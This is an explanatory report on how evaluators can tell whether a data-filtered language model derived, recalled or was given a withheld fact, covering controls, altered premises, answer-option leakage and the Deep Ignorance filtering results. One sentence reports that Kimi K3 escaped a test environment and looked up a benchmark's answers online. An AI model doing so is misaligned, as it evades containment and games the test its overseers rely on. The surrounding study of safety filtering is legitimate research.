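# How to tell whether a language model derived, recalled or was handed a withheld fact

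## The three explanations and why the difference matters

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns facts during training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Some of those facts could help people do harm, so a few developers now try to keep them out of the model by removing documents on a chosen subject from the training data. Sometimes the finished model states a withheld fact anyway. It may have worked the fact out, it may have learned it from a document that the developer failed to remove, or the question may have revealed it. The developer needs to know which happened because each requires a different fix.

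### Pretraining, fine-tuning and filtering

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, they adapt the base model, largely by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Most of a model's information comes from pretraining, but fine-tuning can add facts too, so a withheld fact can still enter the model if developers filter only the pretraining text.

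Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, helps with problems that take several steps. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect what produced the answer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it, so developers filter the data before training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tried this. A classifier, itself a small language model, scored every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers deleted every document that scored above a threshold and trained a model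 from scratch on the rest. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number of examples of unfiltered text.

A filtered model is one trained on the reduced data, and a withheld fact is one the filter was meant to remove from that data. The filter scores whole documents, so a long article on a permitted subject can pass even if one sentence states a withheld fact. Classifiers also make mistakes that are hard to foresee. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions did best. But when they added that model as a second step in the real filter, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on the harmful questions rose slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

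### Three explanations of a correct answer

Dijkstra's algorithm is a harmless example of a fact that could be withheld. Edsger Dijkstra published it in 1959, and it finds the shortest route from one town to every other town on a road map. It keeps a provisional distance for each town. In every round, it picks the nearest town whose distance is still provisional, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this town shortens the route to its neighbours. Suppose a developer filtered out the documents about this algorithm, but the model still writes it correctly when someone asks for a fast route-finding program.

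The model may have derived it. A model that knows what a road map is could do so from two premises, meaning permitted facts from which the withheld one follows: lengths add up along a route, and no road has a negative length. Any other route to the nearest town whose distance is still provisional would first have to pass through another provisional town, which is at least as far away, and the remaining road cannot make the total shorter. So the nearest town's distance is already final, and repeating this step settles the distances for the whole map.

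The model may instead have recalled the algorithm from its training data. A manual for network equipment might describe the procedure without naming it, and a student's homework might contain the code without comments. A filter that looks for discussions of Dijkstra's algorithm could miss both.

The third explanation, prompt leakage, covers anything in the question, answer options, examples, tools or feedback that gives the fact away. It can be subtle. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to suppress their recall of the algorithm they had already learned, then asked them to invent an "O(N²)" method for maps without negative lengths. O(N²) means that the number of steps may grow with the square of N, the number of towns. A program that settles one town per round and looks through the whole list of towns each time takes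 about N times N steps. The time limit therefore hints at the structure of the solution, and the mention of negative lengths hints at the premise the solution depends on.

Open hints helped much more. The small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a working program in 55.5% of attempts with no hint beyond the task, in 70.3% with a general hint about the approach and in 85.9% with a step-by-step explanation. Tools can also leak answers. In August 2026, the model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

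Luck matters a lot on multiple-choice tests, though it plays no part in writing a forty-line program. The filtered model of Chen and colleagues got 30.8% of the harmful questions right, and the unfiltered one got 33.7%. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest evenly, the filtered model knew about 8% of the answers and the unfiltered one about 12%. Roughly three in four of the filtered model's correct answers would then be guesses, with no derivation to find.

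A model can also infer a fact without writing out its reasoning. The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* describes how a model might combine permitted facts during training, so that it has already reached the conclusion before anyone asks. Something similar happens with grammar. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) removed sentences with particular constructions from the training text, and the models still generalised to those constructions from indirect evidence. This report counts such inference as derivation because the training text contained no statement of what was withheld for the model to recall.

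A correct answer looks the same however the model produced it. For this reason, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* against judging reasoning by final answers. They distinguish reasoning from memorization and comprehension. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem, memorization as the near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen, and comprehension as learned associations that survive rewording. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memorization or comprehension. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth, but after ten thousand it may need only a familiar pattern to solve the next one.

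Their "memorization" is narrower than recall, though. A model that learned about the algorithm from a French textbook and explains it in English has not reproduced any text exactly, but from the developer's point of view the filter has still failed.

### Derivation and recall as claims about causes

Evaluators can rarely see inside a model to check whether it derived or recalled an answer, so it is easier to define these terms by what would have happened under different conditions. A model recalled Dijkstra's algorithm if it would no longer give the correct answer after being retrained without any of the remaining documents that state the algorithm, in any wording. It derived the algorithm if it would still answer correctly after that retraining, but not if the premises were removed from the training data as well. Prompt leakage can be defined without retraining, because it means the same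 model would have failed if the prompt had left out the words that gave the answer away.

Researchers already have a measure with this structure. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a definition that Zhang and colleagues gave in 2023, counterfactual memorization. For a training text x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

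The averages cover many random selections of training data and the chance variation between training runs, so they describe a tendency, not a particular answer. A large difference means seeing x caused the good performance on x. But x is a single text. If a thousand documents state a fact, deleting one leaves 999, and the difference will be near zero even for a model that is reciting the fact. To test a withheld fact, the comparison has to remove every document that states it.

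Changing the question takes far less work than retraining the model, and it can partly separate the explanations. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studies models that sometimes solved school maths problems with no reasoning trace, either because they computed the answer silently or because they had memorised it. The paper proposes editing the problem to tell which. A small edit that alters the meaning should change the answer of a model that reasons, while a model that has memorised the solution may still give the old answer. Rewording the problem without altering its meaning should not affect the answer of a model that reasons, but may cause one that memorised the solution to fail. In the road-map case, the evaluator could allow one road to have a negative length. The argument for declaring the nearest town final then no longer holds, and a model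 that still writes Dijkstra's algorithm is probably not working from the premises.

Real answers often have mixed causes. A model might remember one line from a forum post, "always take the closest town you haven't finished", and infer for itself how to update the distances and when to stop. Suppose it succeeds in 80% of attempts, but in only 10% if either the post or the premises are deleted. Each deletion alone lowers the success rate by 70 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 140 points, more than the 80% success rate they are meant to explain. The answer can't sensibly be divided into a recalled share and a derived share, because each part was of little use without the other.

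The test above is more likely to mislead in the opposite case, where a model has both a complete leftover description and the ability to work the algorithm out. Deleting the description doesn't change the answer, because the model can derive it instead, so the answer counts as derived even if the model was reciting. That is the right result for a developer deciding whether to filter again, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know what the model did on this occasion, which takes different evidence to establish.

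A model can't infer the surname Dijkstra from road maps, so if it labels its program correctly, it has recalled at least the name, whether it derived or recalled the method. The name may also help it find the rest of the algorithm. When Zhao and colleagues blocked models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing the weights, success rates fell by 19 to 39%.

### What follows from each verdict

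If the model recalled the fact, the developer needs to improve the filter by lowering its threshold, using a better classifier, or searching for the kind of document that slipped through. If the prompt leaked the fact, the developer needs to fix the test, and the filter may be fine. If the model derived the fact, deleting more statements of it will not help, because the model is not using them. The developer can delete the premises instead, but these are useful knowledge; Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Otherwise, the developer has to accept that the model can reach the fact and rely on other safeguards, such as screening its output.

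A developer who thinks the model recalled a fact it derived will keep deleting documents to no effect. The opposite mistake may lead the developer to give up on a filter that one more pass would have fixed.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave a current example in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the exercises for reinforcement learning (the stage with rewards and penalties), while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The predecessor, K3, scored 33.3%, according to Constantin.

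The test measures a skill more than single facts, but it is still unclear where the 81 points come from. General programming ability may be enough to rebuild most of what the filter removed, or a good deal of security material may have got past the filter. The two scores are consistent with either explanation. The difference matters more than usual here because Moonshot planned to publish the weights, and it cannot filter again once other people have downloaded them.

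### The first-principles objection

In online discussions in 2025 and 2026, critics of filtering argued that derivation will become the normal case, since people first discovered every existing technology without having read about it. A filtered model keeps general science and scattered traces of the withheld facts from news reports, fiction and neighbouring fields. A model that reasons well enough can combine these using the same skills that make it useful for everything else. On this view, a developer can prevent reconstruction only by crippling the model's knowledge of whole sciences or its ability to reason. The critics added that a model with web search can look the fact up.

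Filtering researchers reply that this objection is mostly prediction, and that the measurements so far are more favorable to filtering than it implies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for instance, presents filtering as a safeguard that resists later tampering with the model. The most relevant result is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual word pieces instead of whole documents. If better models filled the gaps more easily, filtering should weaken as models grow. Instead, it grew stronger across models spanning two orders of magnitude, and for the largest it slowed learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000 in computing power. This is evidence against the critics, but it measures how much training a model needs to become competent in the subject, not what a much stronger model could work out in a long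 reasoning trace. By the autumn of 2026, at least one filtering researcher expected aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

Whether a model can derive a withheld fact depends heavily on how far the fact lies from what the model still knows. With their recall suppressed and no hints, the three models that Zhao and colleagues tested all rebuilt Dijkstra's algorithm at least some of the time, the best of them in 88.3% of attempts. None of them rebuilt Strassen's method, a much less obvious algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers, or eight others of the twenty algorithms tested. Those models had 4 to 12 billion parameters (weights), though, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion, so it may be able to derive facts that they could not.

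## Choosing facts that can tell derivation from recall

A model can derive a withheld fact only if the fact follows from something else it knows, so an evaluator should decide which withheld facts are derivable before the test. Deciding afterwards is unreliable, because almost any fact looks derivable to someone who has just read a model's argument for it.

Kepler's third law, for example, relates a planet's distance from its star to the time it takes to complete an orbit: the square of the time is proportional to the cube of the distance. A planet four times as far out therefore takes eight times as long. If a filter removed every statement of this law, the law would still follow from what physics textbooks teach about gravity and circular motion, but the year Johannes Kepler published it, 1619, can't be derived from physics.

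### What follows from the remaining facts

The most exact account of derivability comes from research on unlearning, the altering of a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) represents each fact as two objects joined by a relation, and adds rules for inferring new facts from old ones. The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus every fact that can be derived from it by applying the rules repeatedly.

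In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model has learned that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. A third fact, that Camila's child is Wyatt, follows from these and so belongs to the closure. Removing only this third fact achieves little, because the model can still derive it from the other two. Wu and colleagues count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it lies outside the closure of everything the model retains. Here it would be enough to remove either of the two supporting facts along with the target. The rule ignores stepchildren, so it holds in the study's invented world but not in every real family.

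That world has 100 people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then tried to remove 55 family relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. For each attempt they measured how much of a smallest sufficient set of facts the method had removed, and how many of the other facts survived. (They call the first measure "recall", which here doesn't mean a model recalling a fact.) No method reached 80% on both measures with any model. Gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, could erase a target on its own with little other damage. Also removing the facts that supported the target did much more damage, since a single target could require the removal of more than ten facts. In the best case, the model lost 23% of its other facts when the method had removed 80%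 of the set.

These figures show only which facts survived, not whether the models ever combined them. A closure includes everything that can be reached by reasoning, in any number of steps. Strassen's method follows from ordinary arithmetic, yet the small models in the algorithm experiments never reconstructed it. A fact must be "derivable" in this sense for a model to derive it, but a given model may still be unable to do so.

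To show that a fact is derivable, the evaluator can write the derivation out. For Kepler's law and circular orbits, this takes a few lines. Let r be the distance, T the time for one orbit and k a number that depends on the star's mass. Gravity accelerates the planet towards the star by k/r². Anything moving in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre by v²/r. The planet covers the circumference 2πr in time T, so v = 2πr/T. Setting the two accelerations equal gives

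4π²r/T² = k/r², and therefore T² = (4π²/k) r³.

The premises are the two formulas for acceleration. The evaluator can ask the filtered model for each formula separately, and a model that lacks either probably did not use this derivation.

Showing that a fact is underivable is harder, because the evaluator has to rule out every way the model could derive it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of route, which make a useful checklist. The most obvious is a chain of relations, as when a person's citizenship reveals their continent. A model can also apply a general rule to a particular case, transfer a property between two names for the same thing, identify the only thing that meets two conditions, eliminate every alternative but one, or infer that something is false because its consequence did not occur.

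A model can sometimes derive facts that look arbitrary, such as Dijkstra's surname. If one surviving document mentions that the inventor of the route-finding algorithm won the 1972 Turing Award, and another lists the winners, the model can work out the name.

Questioning a model will not find every route either. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, searched two models for facts from the Harry Potter novels that together implied a target fact. For instance, if Ron and Ginny Weasley have the same parents, they are siblings. With Gemma4-31B, questions alone led to 828 valid routes to the targets. Reading further candidate names from the model's internal layers raised the total to 1,376. A map of relationships extracted from the books contained 2,794 routes whose every step was within the model's knowledge. One written derivation proves that a fact is derivable, but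 outside a toy world, calling a fact underivable usually means only that nobody has found a route.

### Deciding which premises stay

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning as a test of discovery. The evaluator picks a result, such as a theorem, and makes the model forget it and its "forget-closure". The closure includes every statement, proof and paraphrase of the result, the intermediate results that entail it, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it. The model then has to produce the result again using only "permitted axioms and tools", and the evaluator checks its answer with a proof checker or hidden test cases. Yang ran no experiments, but others have since tried versions of the idea.

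Taken literally, the proposal can't work, because the axioms entail the theorem and so belong in its forget-closure. If the evaluator removes everything that entails the theorem, the model has nothing left to derive it from. Deep unlearning, as Wu and colleagues define it, aims for this outcome, in which the target no longer follows from what remains. A model that still gave the right answer would have to be recalling or guessing. Yang avoids the problem by letting the axioms stay, but doesn't explain how to distinguish them from the building blocks that must be removed.

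One of Yang's own examples shows why the choice of fact matters. The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm finds a word in a long text. Suppose it is looking for "ababc" and has matched "abab", but the next letter doesn't match. A simple search would start again one letter after its previous starting point. This algorithm uses the fact that the last two letters it matched, "ab", are also the first two letters of the word, so it can continue from there without rereading anything. A table called the prefix function stores these overlaps for every position in the word. Yang suggests that the model might rediscover the method by "reasoning about prefix functions", but the prefix function is most of the invention. Rediscovering the method is therefore much easier for a model that has retained the prefix function than for one that has lost it and must derive it too.

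The evaluator needs to write down which premises were not withheld, and the verdict should mention them. "The model derived Kepler's law from the inverse-square law of gravity" is a claim that can be checked. If the inverse-square law had also been withheld, the model would have needed a different starting point, such as a table of planetary distances and orbital times, which is closer to what Kepler had.

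Removing too much can also spoil the test by damaging the model, because a model that can no longer reason will fail to rederive the target whether or not derivation was possible. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove the targets and all the supporting facts they had found, Gemma4-31B's score on a general reasoning test fell from 0.81 to zero. Removing a smaller selection that still broke every known route to the targets left it at 0.70. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, lost almost no reasoning ability even under the full removal.

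When a model is trained on filtered data, the filter has already determined which facts were removed. An evaluator who lists the premises is therefore assuming that they got through the filter, which is one more reason to ask the model for each premise before the test.

### Control facts

Control facts are withheld facts that the model could not reach by reasoning from the premises. If it gets them right anyway, the cause must be recall, prompt leakage or luck. Arbitrary names, dates and measured values are good candidates, but each needs checking because some can be calculated or guessed. For example, the time Mars takes to orbit the Sun, about 1.9 years, can be calculated from Kepler's law and the fact that Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A model that knows some mythology has a fair chance of guessing the names of Mars's moons, Phobos and Deimos, because they are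 named after two sons of the Greek war god. The year of the moons' discovery, 1877, is a better control.

Birthplace and birth year are weaker controls than they seem in the invented families of Wu and colleagues. No rule yields either fact, but the researchers made the families realistic, so children usually share a parent's birthplace and have birth years that depend on their mother's. A model that knows the relatives can therefore guess both facts better than chance.

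Researchers who study word-for-word memorization face the same problem, since a model can sometimes complete a sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by comparing training text with matched text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia, the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings (a token is a word or piece of a word) of unseen passages about 24% as often as endings it had trained on. An evaluator can borrow the method by adding questions about invented people or events, with answers drawn at random from a realistic range, so that a model can only get them right by luck.

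The controls also have to appear in the unfiltered data as often as the derivable facts do. If each derivable fact appeared in 500 documents and each control in five, far more copies of the derivable facts would get past the filter, and the model would do better on them without deriving anything. The question format should match too, since answer options can reveal facts.

An illustrative example shows how the comparison works. A filtered model answers 200 questions about derivable facts and 200 about matched controls. It gets 46 of the derivable facts right (23%) and 14 of the controls (7%), a gap of 16 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

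√(0.23 × 0.77/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) ≈ 0.035.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 7 points either way, so the gap is probably between 9 and 23 points, and chance is unlikely to explain it. If recall, leakage and luck produce correct answers at the same rate in both groups, they account for about 14 of the 46 correct answers on derivable facts, and derivation accounts for the other 32. We can't tell which 32 were derived. Each of the 46 answers has roughly a 70% chance of being a derivation, which is too uncertain to settle an individual case.

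This result depends mostly on the assumption of equal rates. If the derivable facts leaked through the filter more easily, so that the model would have got 14% of them right without any derivation, then derivation explains only 9 points. If that percentage were a little over three times the control rate, derivation would explain nothing. The 95% interval doesn't account for this error, because it covers only the chance variation from asking a limited number of questions. Asking thousands more would narrow the interval without reducing the error. The interval is also too narrow if many of the facts come from the same few documents, since those facts get through the filter together or not at all.

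The rates are likely to differ because derivable facts tend to appear inside explanations, in many wordings and in neighbouring subjects, while dates and measurements often sit in tables. In experiments with invented events, *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models learned facts better from varied documents than from structured lists. A model may therefore learn one fact much better than another that appears in the same number of documents, so the evaluator should match the kind of document as well as the number. The controls can also leak more than the derivable facts, in which case the gap understates how much the model derived. For example, a filter aimed at Kepler's law would delete the textbook chapter but might keep a biography that mentions 1619.

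### Altered premises and paraphrases

Controls give evidence about a group of facts, while an altered premise, like the road of negative length in Dijkstra's case, tests a single fact. For Kepler's law, the question could describe a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. Replacing k/r² with k/r³ in the derivation gives T² = (4π²/k) r⁴, so a planet four times as far out takes 16 times as long to orbit, instead of 8. A model that works from the premises should answer 16, and one that recites Kepler's law will answer 8. Paraphrasing the original question changes only the wording, so the answer should still be 8.

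The researchers behind *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tried both kinds of edit on school maths problems in 11 languages. They kept only problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing a reasoning trace. Then they changed a single number in each problem, or reworded and reordered the text. These are the results for English:

| Model size (parameters) | Gave the old answer after a number changed, without trace | The same, with trace | Correct after a paraphrase, without trace | The same, with trace |
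|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The problems were harder in Swahili. Without a reasoning trace, the smallest model gave the original answer to 52% of the problems with a changed number and solved only 45% of the paraphrased ones.

The researchers conclude that the models had memorised some problems but mostly worked the answers out. The 30% or so probably overestimates memorisation, because about 10% of the edited problems happened to keep their original answer, and with ten attempts per problem, the old answer had many chances to turn up. The paraphrase scores without a trace also need correcting, because a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts may well fail all ten the next time, even with the same wording. Asking the unchanged question again would show how much of the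 drop the rewording caused.

A paraphrase is the weaker of the two tests for withheld facts because it can expose a model that memorised one exact text, but not one that learned Kepler's law from a dozen different textbooks.

### Why failing an altered question does not prove recall

A wrong answer to an altered question does not by itself show that the model had only remembered the original answer, because altered questions are harder in themselves. One reason, according to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), is that training text mostly describes the world as it is. A model sees many questions like whether 6 is divisible by 2, but few that change a premise and ask what would follow. It may therefore reason well about ordinary cases and still handle hypothetical ones badly.

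The clearest evidence comes from *NewtonBench*, a benchmark in which Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) changed the operators or exponents of 12 well-known physical laws to make 108 new ones, for instance by turning a square into a cube. Reciting the textbook law fails on every task, so the model has to find the altered law by choosing inputs for simulated experiments and studying the results. Each law appears once on its own, once in a simple system and once in a complex one, which makes 324 tasks.

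The researchers tested 11 models. GPT-5, the best of them, found 88% of the most heavily altered laws when they stood alone, but only 40% of the same laws inside complex systems. GPT-5 had the same memory of the original laws in both settings, so memory can't explain the difference. Tiny measurement errors in the simulated data lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%. Being able to run code lowered Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 51% to 41%, perhaps because the model settled too early on a formula that fitted the data fairly well.

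Better handling of evidence can also raise the score of an unchanged model. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite keep a running record of its hypotheses and the results for and against each. Its NewtonBench score rose from 47% to 61%, although its weights, and so its memories, were the same. Without the record, the model made claims in 25% of all attempts that its own data did not support, and in 16% it kept a hypothesis after noticing that the evidence conflicted with it. A remembered law might explain some errors of the second kind, but a model can also keep a wrong hypothesis that it came up with itself.

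The evaluator should record which wrong answer the model gives. In the universe where gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, an answer of 8 is some evidence of recall, because 8 is the correct answer to the original question. An answer of 12 is only a mistake. The model may also answer 8 because it took the strange premise for a typo, which the evaluator can check by asking it how gravity works in this universe.

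Including a version in which nothing has changed also helps. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a simulated room where three balls obey ordinary physics, along with 14 other basic scenes that each change a single law. If a model also fails in the ordinary room, it is having trouble with the task, regardless of what it remembers.

Passing an altered question is also limited evidence that a model derived the original fact. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that NewtonBench keeps the general form of the familiar laws, so a model can start from a remembered law and adjust it. They built 22 stranger worlds, some with hidden particles or with forces that change over time, and the strongest of 11 models passed only about half. The same objection applies to withheld facts. A model that recalled Kepler's law along with its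 textbook derivation could redo the algebra with the new exponent and answer 16. That would show it can reason from the premises, but it would have learned the law from a document the filter missed.

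## Checking what the question gives away

Control facts and altered premises don't help much if the question itself supplies the withheld fact. A test can give the fact away through its answer options, worked examples, wording that names the method, a stated goal that reveals a solution exists, search tools, or feedback after failed attempts. The basic check for each is to remove it, ask the same model again and compare the scores.

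### Answer options

The *Deep Ignorance* study shows how much answer options can reveal. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology that someone could misuse. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens: 500 billion from web pages, then 50 billion from a mixture with more science and more questions and answers. The strong filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, removing about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the later documents. The weak filter worked the same way on the web pages, but in the later stage a classifier rechecked the flagged documents and kept nearly half of them. The training was otherwise the same, so the missing documents should explain any large difference in scores. Filtering hardly changed general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a broad exam covering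 57 subjects: the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strongly filtered one 43.2% and the weakly filtered one 44.8%.

To measure the withheld knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-option questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest option scored 46%. Question writers probably qualify the correct option until it is exactly right and take less care with the others. For example, a question might ask why outer planets take longer to orbit the Sun and offer three options of a few words each, plus a fourth that reads "they have farther to travel and also move more slowly, because the Sun's gravity is weaker there". Someone who knows no astronomy would still pick the fourth.

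O'Brien and colleagues then showed three other models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the test, because its training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out the following March. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, 32% of the test. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 14% (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501), or 179 questions. Some questions are evidently easy for different models to answer from the options alone.

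The researchers called these 405 the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust ones. They then compared their own models on each group, with the questions restored:

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by only 9 on the robust ones. If the shortcuts depended only on length and style, deleting biology text shouldn't have lowered the score on those questions so much. Many of them may instead be easy because a model that knows the subject can spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

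In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three general tests, and every model beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on school science. In 180 reasoning traces, some models relied on shallow cues, such as which number looked "messiest", but more often models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

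A model that scores well from the answer options alone may have recognised the question and known the answer, so its score doesn't prove that the options leaked the fact. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can run the filtered and unfiltered models on the options alone. A cue such as length should help both about equally, while knowledge of the withheld subject should mainly help the unfiltered one.

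Some questions that give away their answers are easy to fix. Balepur and colleagues studied one that asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

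For larger tests, *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question if at least two of three models answer it correctly from the options alone. This catches more shortcuts than requiring all three to succeed, but also more lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, all three would be right on 1.6% of them and at least two would be right on 15.6%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) suggests pooling the options of several related questions into one list and having the model choose each question's answer from it. A long, careful option may still look correct, but the model has to match it to the right question.

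### Hiding the options from each other

The cloze format goes further, because the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator places each possible answer after the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it:

score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log p(each token of a, given the question and the earlier tokens of a),

where n is the length of answer a. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by n, long answers would usually lose, since every extra token lowers the total.

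O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. On the remaining 1,076, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the strongly filtered one 24.4% and the weakly filtered one 26.8%. Guessing would usually give between 22.4% and 27.6% on that many questions, so both filtered models were at chance. Without the list, the models could not compare the options, eliminate implausible ones or pick the odd one out. Only a learned connection between the question and its answer could help, and the filter had removed most of the text that teaches such connections.

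A chance-level score on a cloze test is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks, though, because the format is hard even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test and 46.3% on the cloze version. Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by 9 points on the robust questions but did no better on the cloze ones. A model may know an answer but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) favours having the model write its own answer and a grader check whether it means the same as a reference answer, which avoids this problem.

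### What the gap above 25% could mean

On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above chance. With 868 questions, luck rarely moves a score by more than 3 points, so something other than luck must have helped.

One possible explanation is leftover cues, since the screening removed only the 405 questions that all three models got right. Llama 3.3 picked the right option for 696 of the 1,273 questions when it saw only the options. Without the 405 removed questions, it got 291 of the 868 robust questions right, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. Llama 3.3 therefore scored about as well from the options alone as the filtered models did with the questions in view, although it is much larger and may have used knowledge of biology that they lacked.

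Elimination could also explain the filtered models' scores of 34 or 35%. A model that uses permitted biology to rule out one wrong option per question, and guesses among the other three, will score 33%. That involves some reasoning, but the model hasn't derived the withheld fact. The filtered models may instead have recalled some answers from documents that the filter missed. If they guessed at random on the other questions, they would need to know about one answer in eight to reach their scores.

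The cloze results count against recall as the main cause. The unfiltered model's lead over chance shrank from 18 points on the robust questions to 11 on the cloze test. If the strongly filtered model's lead had shrunk in the same proportion, the model would have scored about 31% on the cloze test, but it scored 24%. This comparison is rough because the two tests use different sets of questions, but it suggests that the filtered models mostly needed to see the answer options.

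The researchers also tested whether the filter had lowered scores simply by removing exam-like text. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them barely changed.

Training on false statements can even raise a model's score. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had replaced advanced biology with false statements. They expected this to lower the filtered models' scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting cues in the test.

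The most direct way to explain the gap is to give the filtered model only the answer options from the robust questions. If it still scores 34%, the questions contributed nothing, and the gap is not evidence of derivation. If its score falls to 25%, the model was using the questions, and control facts can help show whether it recalled the answers or reasoned its way to them.

### Passages and search tools

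A filtered model can still use a withheld fact when the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and told it not to always make the correct answer the longest. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

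By contrast, filtering held up well against retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still showed less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own processing of a subject, reduced how much the abstracts helped the filtered models. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt.

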